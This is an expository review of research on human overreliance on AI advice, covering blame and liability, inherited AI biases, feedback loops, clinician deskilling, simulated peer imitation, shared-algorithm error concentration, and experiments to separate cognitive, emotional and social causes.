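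Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, to judge physicians whose decisions had harmed a patient. Physicians faced a lower risk of liability if they accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care than if they rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care did not similarly protect them. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan if an AI had detected it. A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even findings she believes are false alarms.

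Lawmakers could protect professionals who follow an approved system, but if that protection were complete, a physician who cared only about blame would accept every printout, however poor the machine. In the table, reducing the blame for following wrong advice to zero moves the switch point to zero. A court could instead ask whether the physician's decision was reasonable given the tracing and the machine's known error rate, but it would need a record of what she saw and her reasons.

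## Reliance over time and across populations

Most experiments on AI advice test people one at a time in a single short session. A physician who uses an ECG machine for years may change in ways that researchers cannot observe in such a session. She may learn the machine's mistakes and repeat them when she works without it, or lose the skill she needs to catch them. She also works alongside colleagues who copy one another's habits and depend on the same machine.

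### Keeping a system's mistakes after it is gone

If a system always makes the same mistake, people may learn the mistake from it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people then repeat the mistake without the system. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. Some also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was right on 50 of 60 pictures but wrong on all ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

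In the second experiment, with 199 people, those working alone misclassified 6% of these ten pictures, while those with the AI misclassified 35%. Everyone then classified 25 more pictures alone. The error rate on the 40/60 pictures fell to 18% among people who had had the AI, but was still more than three times the 5% rate among people who had never had it.

The carry-over may have occurred because people were slow to start looking carefully again once the AI was gone, or because they had learned to see such pictures as the AI classified them. Five of the new pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not. Careless looking would not obviously favour one answer, so this result suggests some learning.

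A third experiment, with 197 people, reversed the order for half of them. People who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the 40/60 pictures while using it and 33% afterwards without it. Those who started without the AI misclassified 7%, but their error rate also rose to 37% once they had it. Vicente and Matute had expected practising first without the AI to protect people. Answering first did help the trainee teachers in Yan's experiment, but they had judged the same case before they saw the advice on it.

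Vicente and Matute describe the AI's influence as long-term, but they tested people only minutes after the AI was removed. Scores also varied so widely that a minority of participants probably made most of the errors. It is unclear whether the effect would last until the next day, or continue once people got feedback from real patients.

### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, used nearly the same task to test a simple remedy. In the first experiment, they told some of the 175 participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about accuracy. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the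 kind of picture the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What people learned about AI errors | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
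| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had read a warning about the AI's errors did better after the AI was removed than people who had read nothing, by 9 to 14 percentage points. The second experiment provides the clearest evidence, because the warning had a statistically significant effect across the whole task. In the first, the difference after the AI was removed was not statistically significant.

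In the third experiment, after the AI was removed, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never had it, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the carry-over. But warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish this.

They also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly.

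People seem to have needed to know which pictures the AI got wrong more than how often it was wrong overall. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about errors estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they followed its wrong recommendations most often. A warning that named the type of picture the AI got wrong might have helped more, but the experiments did not test one.

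Warnings did no visible harm in these experiments, because people almost always classified the other pictures correctly. However, those pictures were so easy that nobody needed the AI's help. In a harder task, a warning could also make people reject correct advice.

### Feedback between biased people and biased systems

An AI can also learn people's mistakes from its training data and then pass them on to other people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias through these steps in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

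The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on those answers. It classified 65% of new sets as more sad, a much larger bias than in the answers themselves. When they trained the same model on correct answers, it showed almost no bias.

The amplification probably came from noise in the answers. If 53 of every 100 training answers are "sad" but otherwise follow no pattern, a model that always answers "sad" will match 53 of them, while one that guesses evenly will match only about 50. Training for accuracy therefore favours always answering "sad", which turns a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 50. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the model on random answers with a 3-point bias. It then classified every set as sad. When they trained it on answers that were almost all correct but had the same bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

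Next, a new group of 50 people answered, saw the biased model's answer and could then change their own. They changed about a third of the answers that the model contradicted. Their first answers also shifted, from "more sad" for 51% of sets in the first block to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer to the same set, so they must have learned a general tendency from the model rather than copied it.

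The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the model. The second group saw the first group's answers and then judged new sets, answering "more sad" 55% of the time. A third group saw the second group's answers and did not become significantly more biased, partly because those answers were less biased than the model's and partly because people changed fewer answers when they thought the disagreement came from another person. People who thought the biased model was a person still became more biased, but their rate of "more sad" answers reached only 55% in the last block.

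Repeated advice can also improve people's own judgment. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points in the answers they gave before seeing its estimate. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates rose by only about two points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers' measures showed equal influence.

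The researchers in the face experiment did not train a second model on answers from people the first had biased, so nobody knows whether the bias would keep growing, settle or shrink if the loop continued. People working alone tended to lose their initial bias with practice. A company could break the loop by training its next model on their answers or on checked answers.

### Losing the skill needed to judge advice

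Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described a second long-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator no longer practises the work and so becomes worse at it, yet needs more skill than before because the machine tends to fail when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge concluded that operators may need more training than they did before automation.

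The same argument applies to advice, because a physician uses her own ability to read tracings when she decides whether a printout is wrong. Suppose a machine misreads 100 of 1,000 tracings. She checks them all and recognises 80 of the errors, so 980 final readings are correct. After several years of signing printouts, she recognises only 50, and 950 are correct. The hospital still gets more correct readings than the 900 it would get from the machine alone, and may not notice that uncaught errors have risen from 20 to 50.

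The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

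*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

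The study was observational, and the review lists several other explanations for the fall. Detection might already have been declining, the season might have mattered, or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas. A control group of doctors without the software would have helped rule these out. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

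If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. If they were only searching less actively, a reminder might restore their performance quickly.

The loss could matter even if the software stays on, because a doctor who searches less actively would be more likely to miss an adenoma that the software also fails to mark. The Polish study did not measure this, because it compared only colonoscopies done without the software. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that AI still finds more cancers overall, but added that unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale.

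A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

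| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the software was removed, the less experienced doctors had 1.03 times their original odds of finding a polyp (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34), and the experienced doctors had 0.93 times theirs (0.76 to 1.12). Both estimates adjust for differences between doctors but not between their patients. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither lost nor gained skill.

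But the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. The lower end of the interval for experienced doctors corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Norwegian software also did not measurably help the experienced doctors while it was on. Perhaps they paid little attention to it and so did not come to depend on it. If so, they could not have lost skill through dependence, and the two studies may not conflict.

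A hospital could look for such a loss by testing doctors regularly with the system off. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a measure for this:

drift rate = (unaided performance now − unaided performance earlier) / time between the tests

If a physician reads 80% of tracings correctly in January and 74% in July, her drift rate is −1 percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida tried their measures only in a simulation, so they offer a way to track skill but no evidence of how fast people lose it. Each test would also need to include enough tracings to distinguish a real decline from chance.

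### Imitation in a simulated population

The processes described so far can affect people who never see how others use AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* simulates what happens when people can see this. Each of the 400 simulated people, or agents, faces 100 tasks in turn. An agent can solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer.

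Agents differ in ability and in how well they verify the AI's answers. They tend to choose the option with the best expected result after subtracting effort, and that expectation depends on how good they believe the AI is. An agent who verifies an answer learns how good it was, while one who accepts it unchecked gets a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is.

The simulation scores overreliance by giving 1 point for each wrong answer accepted unchecked and half a point for each partly right one, then averaging over all decisions. With hard tasks and a weak AI, the score was about 0.30.

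Letting agents learn from one another's experience with the AI made their beliefs about it more alike but did not change this score. It stayed between 0.30 and 0.31, whether agents had similar numbers of contacts or a few had very many. To see why, suppose one agent expects the AI to score 0.4 and another expects 0.6. If each moves halfway towards their average, they expect 0.45 and 0.55. They disagree less, but the average is still 0.5.

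This holds when everyone's influence is balanced, or when agents share results that equally represent the AI's quality. A colleague's experience is then another sample of the same AI's work, which is as likely to lower an agent's trust as to raise it. The average can change if agents pass on opinions instead of results and the best-connected agents hold unusual opinions. When the best-connected agents started out sceptical, overreliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

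The result changed when seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive to agents. The overreliance score rose to about 0.51, and the share of decisions in which agents verified the answer fell from 29% to 0.4%, even though the AI was no worse and the agents were no less able. Each agent who stopped checking gave its contacts another reason to stop. Real people might copy others in this way because they take unchecked acceptance as a sign that checking is unnecessary, or because they don't want to stand out.

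The simulation also compared remedies at a moderate level of peer influence, where agents verified only 4% of the time. Making verification easier raised this to 12%. Letting agents see when others verified raised it to 100%, but this was to be expected because the simulation made this influence more than three times as strong as the influence towards unchecked use. Weaker versions restored verification only partly.

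### When a population can tip

A simplified version of the model shows how two identical populations could end up with opposite habits. In it, everyone either accepts answers unchecked or takes care. Let u be the share who accept unchecked. The population settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the strength of peer influence, and c is the net advantage of care, or how much better off people are taking care when nobody influences them. The choice sharpness, θ, measures how consistently people pick the option that seems better. When θ is low, their choices are nearly random.

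Two stable outcomes are possible only if θs is greater than 4. The curve on the right-hand side is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is θs/4. If this slope is below 1, any increase in unchecked use leads to a smaller further increase, so the population has only one stable outcome. If the slope is above 1, an increase can lead to a larger further increase.

With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, so the condition holds. But two stable outcomes exist at these values only when c is between about 0.26 and 0.34. Outside that range, the advantage of care is either large enough that nearly everyone takes care or small enough that nearly everyone stops.

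At c = 0.30, the population settles with either about 7% or about 93% accepting answers unchecked. If 40% do so at first, putting 0.40 into the right-hand side gives 0.35, putting in 0.35 gives 0.29, and repeating this leads to 0.07. Starting at 60% gives 65%, then 71%, and eventually 93%. The dividing line is 50%, so if slightly more than half the physicians at a hospital sign printouts unchecked, the share could drift towards nearly all of them, whereas it could fall at a similar hospital that starts just below half.

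Recovery would then be harder than prevention. If 93% of people accept answers unchecked, raising the advantage of care from 0.30 to 0.33 still leaves most people not checking. The advantage has to exceed about 0.34 before the careless state disappears. This dependence on a population's history is called hysteresis.

The full simulations showed no hysteresis. Populations that began with high trust in the AI ended up in the same state as those that began with low trust, even when θ was 30. Agents differed from one another, and the advantage of care changed as they learned, so they did not all shift at once. Verification declined smoothly as peer influence grew stronger, which would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

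These numbers all come from assumptions, since the simulation used no data from real workers. An employer could test the simulation by showing some teams how often their colleagues verify AI answers and other teams how often their colleagues accept them unchecked, then recording how often each team verifies.

### Many people, the same mistake

People who never meet can make the same mistake if they consult the same system. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers. At first, each employer has its own reviewer, who wrongly rejects 20% of applicants, and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Then all three employers start following one algorithm, which wrongly rejects only 10%.

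| | Three separate reviewers | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in 3,000 decisions | 600 | 300 |
| Applicants whom all three employers reject | 8 | 100 |

The shared algorithm makes half as many mistakes as separate reviewers, but concentrates them on the same people. If one of three employers wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant still has two independent chances when the employers use separate reviewers, but none when they share the algorithm. An audit of individual decisions would detect the lower error rate but miss this concentration. In practice the difference is smaller, because human reviewers share training and prejudices and often make the same mistakes.

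Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) presents a mathematical model in which firms choose from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can do better by adopting an algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately than its own staff. But if all the firms adopt it, they can end up hiring worse people on average than if they had all relied on their own staff. A firm that chooses later can avoid some of the mistakes in another firm's ranking if it ranks applicants independently, but with a shared ranking it takes the next name on the same list.

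Using different AI systems may only partly solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two independent mistakes on a four-option question would match a third of the time if wrong answers were spread evenly. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

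This matters to anyone who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 questions with four options. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 questions and they will give the same wrong answer on about one, so an answer they agree on is about 98% likely to be right. If instead they are both wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of those, both will be right on 75, and an answer they agree on is only about 89% likely to be right. A physician who treats the second chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation would expect about two of every 100 shared answers to be wrong, when about 11 are.

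## Whether the three kinds of mechanism can be told apart

A neighbour tells a child-protection agency that a boy's parents leave him alone at night. A computer program wrongly gives the family a low risk score because it missed two earlier reports that spelled the family's name differently. Both reports are in the file, but the caseworker accepts the score and closes the case.

Her mistake has at least three possible explanations:

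- The cognitive explanation is that reading the file takes 40 minutes and she expects the score to be right.
- The emotional explanation is that she finds it distressing to decide whether to investigate a family, and accepting the score brings relief.
- The social explanation is that her supervisor would question her if she overrode the score, but if she follows it and is wrong, she can point to the score.

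Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) suggest in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that people who find a decision stressful may be glad to leave it to an algorithm, which fits the emotional explanation. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy observe in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that officials use algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, which fits the social explanation. All three explanations could be true at once, and nobody can tell from a single decision how much each contributed.

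### Changing one thing at a time

The explanations predict different results if the agency changed her work. It could make checking easier by showing earlier reports beside the score. It could make the decision less distressing by having a colleague speak to the families. Or it could keep others from seeing who made each decision by no longer recording the caseworker. The table shows how each change should affect the number of wrong scores she accepts.

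| Change | Cognitive explanation | Emotional explanation | Social explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking becomes easier | Fewer | No change, unless the evidence settles the doubts that distressed her | No change, unless the evidence would help her defend an override |
| The decision becomes less distressing | No change, unless distress kept her from concentrating | Fewer | No change |
| Nobody will see who decided | No change, or more if she now has less reason to check | No change, unless she was distressed about being blamed | Fewer |

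Each change would reduce her errors under only one explanation if there were no exceptions. Given the exceptions, easier checking could reduce her errors under all three explanations, and each of the other changes could reduce them under two.

Anonymity is the most informative change, because the cognitive and social explanations can predict opposite effects. A caseworker who followed the score to avoid blame should follow it less once she is anonymous. But accountability can also make people check the advice, as it seems to have done for Skitka's students, so anonymity could lead her to check less and follow the score more. If both mechanisms operate, their effects could cancel out and anonymity would seem to make no difference.

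Researchers should also record how often she accepts correct scores. Easier checking should help her reject wrong scores while still accepting correct ones. Relief from blame would have the same effect only if she could already tell which scores were wrong. Otherwise she might reject more scores of both kinds.

### The argument against the classification

The many exceptions do not show that the classification is useless. A sceptic could argue that they do, because they prevent researchers from ever establishing which kind of mechanism caused an error. Each of this argument's four premises is at least partly true, but together they do not justify its conclusion.

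One premise is that trust has both cognitive and emotional parts. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate trust as including both belief and personal feeling about a system. Jacomuzzi and colleagues examined ten reviews and found that five named trust, more than named any other mechanism. If a researcher says only that the caseworker trusted the program too much, the explanation could be cognitive or emotional. But researchers can change the parts of trust separately. Evidence that the program often errs should change what the caseworker believes, even if she still finds its scores comforting. Antoniou's distinction between doubting an algorithm and disliking it also assumes that belief and feeling can be separated.

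Another premise is that fear of blame is both emotional and social. The caseworker feels afraid because of what her supervisor may do. A classification can still guide intervention when a cause belongs to more than one class. The agency could change how supervisors respond to overrides or help caseworkers cope with stress, and either might help. The social part can also work without the emotional one, since a calm physician would still have a reason to follow the machine under the blame rules described earlier.

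Many studies also measure supposed mechanisms by questionnaire after the decision. Wolczynski and colleagues waited until the end to ask about mental burden, because asking earlier might have influenced how people responded to the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs and only then rated the pressure and mental load they had felt. People who have followed a lot of advice may conclude afterwards that they felt pressured. Correlations between such ratings and decisions therefore cannot show whether the feeling or the decision came first, a limitation that *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* acknowledges for its own questionnaires.

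Random assignment settles the order of cause and effect. If an agency makes a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers anonymous, their decisions cannot have caused the anonymity. But a change may affect more than one mechanism. For example, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* tested three levels of time pressure, and a deadline can make people anxious as well as leave them less time to check the advice. To isolate one mechanism, researchers must also show that their change had little effect on the others.

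Questionnaires can help with this. In the moral-dilemma experiment, people often hid their private answers from a human majority but almost never from an AI. Yet *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* found no significant difference in how demanding the groups found the task. This fits the idea that the majority exerted social pressure without adding mental effort. The evidence is weak, because the groups were small and the printed statistics are inconsistent. (An F value of 1.60 with 2 and 80 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of .21, not .303.)

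The last premise is that researchers use "overreliance" for both a cause and its result. Of the ten reviews that Jacomuzzi and colleagues mapped, two listed over-reliance as a mechanism and two listed it as an outcome. The reviews also used different labels for what may be the same thing, such as "over-reliance", "over-dependence" and "uncritical acceptance". Six of the ten concerned healthcare, and the search did not cover the main computer-science databases, so the confusion may be more or less common in other fields.

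Researchers can use "overreliance" only for the outcome and name the cause separately. Jacomuzzi and colleagues note that the same overreliance may come from mental shortcuts, an algorithm's apparent authority, its interface, an organisation's incentives, or a combination of these. Researchers cannot identify the cause from the outcome alone, which is a reason to vary the possible causes in experiments.

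### Sorting a rival list

Sunstein and Gaffe attribute algorithm aversion to five main mechanisms: a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction, a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, ignorance about why algorithms perform well, and less forgiveness for algorithms than for people. Their list is a useful test of whether the three kinds of mechanism leave anything out, because it was not designed around them. The table sorts the items by kind and adds some interpretations that Sunstein and Gaffe do not discuss.

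| Reason for rejecting an algorithm | Cognitive version | Emotional version | Social version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for agency | Wants to learn by choosing | Enjoys choosing | Wants others to give her credit |
| Moral or emotional reaction | Thinks the algorithm ignores something important | Feels uneasy | Expects disapproval |
| Belief in human expertise | Thinks experts know more | Wants to protect her self-image as an expert | Fears losing status |
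| Ignorance about why algorithms perform well | Doesn't understand why the advice should be good | None obvious | None obvious |
| Unequal forgiveness | Takes one error as a sign of more | Feels angrier at a machine | Finds a person's error easier to excuse to others |

Ignorance of how an algorithm works is the only reason for rejecting its advice that fits neatly into one of the three kinds of mechanism. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of a program that is better than a person's friends and family at predicting which jokes that person will find funny. People become more willing to use the program when they learn how it works.

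Agency and moral reactions are the hardest to classify. Some people want to make their own choices even if they will choose badly, and Sunstein and Gaffe admit that this desire may be hard to separate from a wish to learn or to take responsibility. Someone may also believe on principle that a human should decide whether to jail a defendant. Neither motive need involve a belief about accuracy, a strong feeling or concern about other people's reactions. The three kinds therefore do not cover everything, and a fourth might be needed for what people value apart from accuracy.

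Values can increase reliance too. The caseworker might accept every score because she thinks it fair to judge all families by the same rule. Making it easier to check the score, relieving her distress or hiding her identity would not remove that reason.

Sunstein and Gaffe also give a longer list of 12 influences, which they sort into internal factors, general comfort with algorithms, and confidence about the specific task. They classify conformity as internal, although it depends on other people. Their example is a study of ride-sharing drivers, who were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice to leave an area where many other drivers had gathered. The drivers may have feared looking foolish, which is a social reason, or thought the crowd knew better, which is both social and cognitive. Some may have been right to stay, because the algorithm aimed to make the best use of all drivers,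 not to maximise each driver's income.

Sunstein and Gaffe recommend addressing several of these mechanisms by showing people how well algorithms perform. Telling the mechanisms apart still matters in practice, because performance data should work best on mistaken beliefs. Someone who objects on principle can accept the data and still object, unless the gain in accuracy is large enough to outweigh the principle.

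### A factorial experiment

In a factorial experiment, researchers vary several factors and test every combination. To separate the explanations of the caseworker's mistake, they could vary whether checking takes two minutes or 40, whether caseworkers do a relaxation exercise before deciding, and whether a supervisor will see their names. They would randomly assign caseworkers to the eight resulting combinations. The relaxation exercise is better than having a colleague speak to the families, because using a colleague might also change whom the families blame.

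Each caseworker should judge several cases, and the researchers should randomly choose which scores are wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also calls for using several tasks in each combination of conditions and varying the quality of the advice. It notes that movement towards advice is not in itself evidence of harm. A separate group of caseworkers could rate how easy, distressing and visible the decisions seemed, to check that each change mainly affected what it was meant to.

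This design could also help distinguish fear of blame from other mechanisms. The next table gives two invented sets of results for how often caseworkers accept wrong scores when checking is slow.

| | Result A: named | Result A: anonymous | Result B: named | Result B: anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation exercise | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Relaxation exercise | 45% | 40% | 45% | 25% |

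In result A, relaxation lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points among named caseworkers but not among anonymous ones, which suggests that the distress behind the errors was mostly fear of blame. In result B, relaxation lowers the error rate by 15 points in both groups, so the distress probably had another source, such as the families' situations. An experiment that tested only named caseworkers could not distinguish these explanations, because it would find the same 15-point drop in both cases.

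Detecting such differences between effects takes many participants. If each person made one decision, researchers would need about 340 people for an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 60% to 45%. They would need about 1,350 for the same chance of detecting that the drop is 15 points in one group and zero in the other. Having each person judge several cases would reduce these numbers.

### Experiments that cross two factors

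No completed experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate two of the three kinds in this way. The closest is an unfinished experiment in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026), registered in March 2026. Five groups of participants forecast demand for products, four of them with advice from an AI. The experiment varies what people learn about the AI's reliability, a cognitive factor, and who is responsible for its errors, a social one. A second experiment will divide accountability into who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output.

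The two factors may still overlap. When participants are not responsible for the AI's errors, an outside team is responsible and also monitors and corrects the AI, so people may follow the advice more because they think the team has made it accurate. The planned groups of about 80 are also small. They would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the effect of the reliability information between the accountability conditions only if that difference were at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

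Other recent experiments vary two factors without separating two kinds of mechanism. Mishra and colleagues varied whether people saw separate assessments of a car and whether they saw an explanation, but both mainly affect how people evaluate the advice. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers graded the same paper. A fictitious report gave it an AI-detection rate of 7% or 87%, with or without some sentences highlighted in red. The high rate lowered grades, and its effect on several measures depended on the highlighting. But the highlighted version also told teachers to review those sentences, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the colour from that of the instruction, and either could have worked through attention, belief or suspicion.

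Su's experiment crossed the AI's communication style with the level of risk, but higher risk can make people check more, worry more and expect more blame, so its effect could be cognitive, emotional or social. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, has a similar problem with accountability. Their experiment varied whether advice came from a person or an algorithm, whether people knew its accuracy, and whether the decision concerned a company's operations or its financial reporting. Reporting involves more accountability, but it is also a different task, so accountability may not be the only reason for a difference between the two.

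*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) combined pressure to perform with different kinds of explanation. Pressure sometimes made reliance on the AI more appropriate and sometimes less, and explanations could reduce the harm it did. This suggests that testing pressure with only one kind of explanation could misrepresent its effect. The result does not identify the mechanism, because pressure may make people try harder, feel anxious or worry about how others will judge them.
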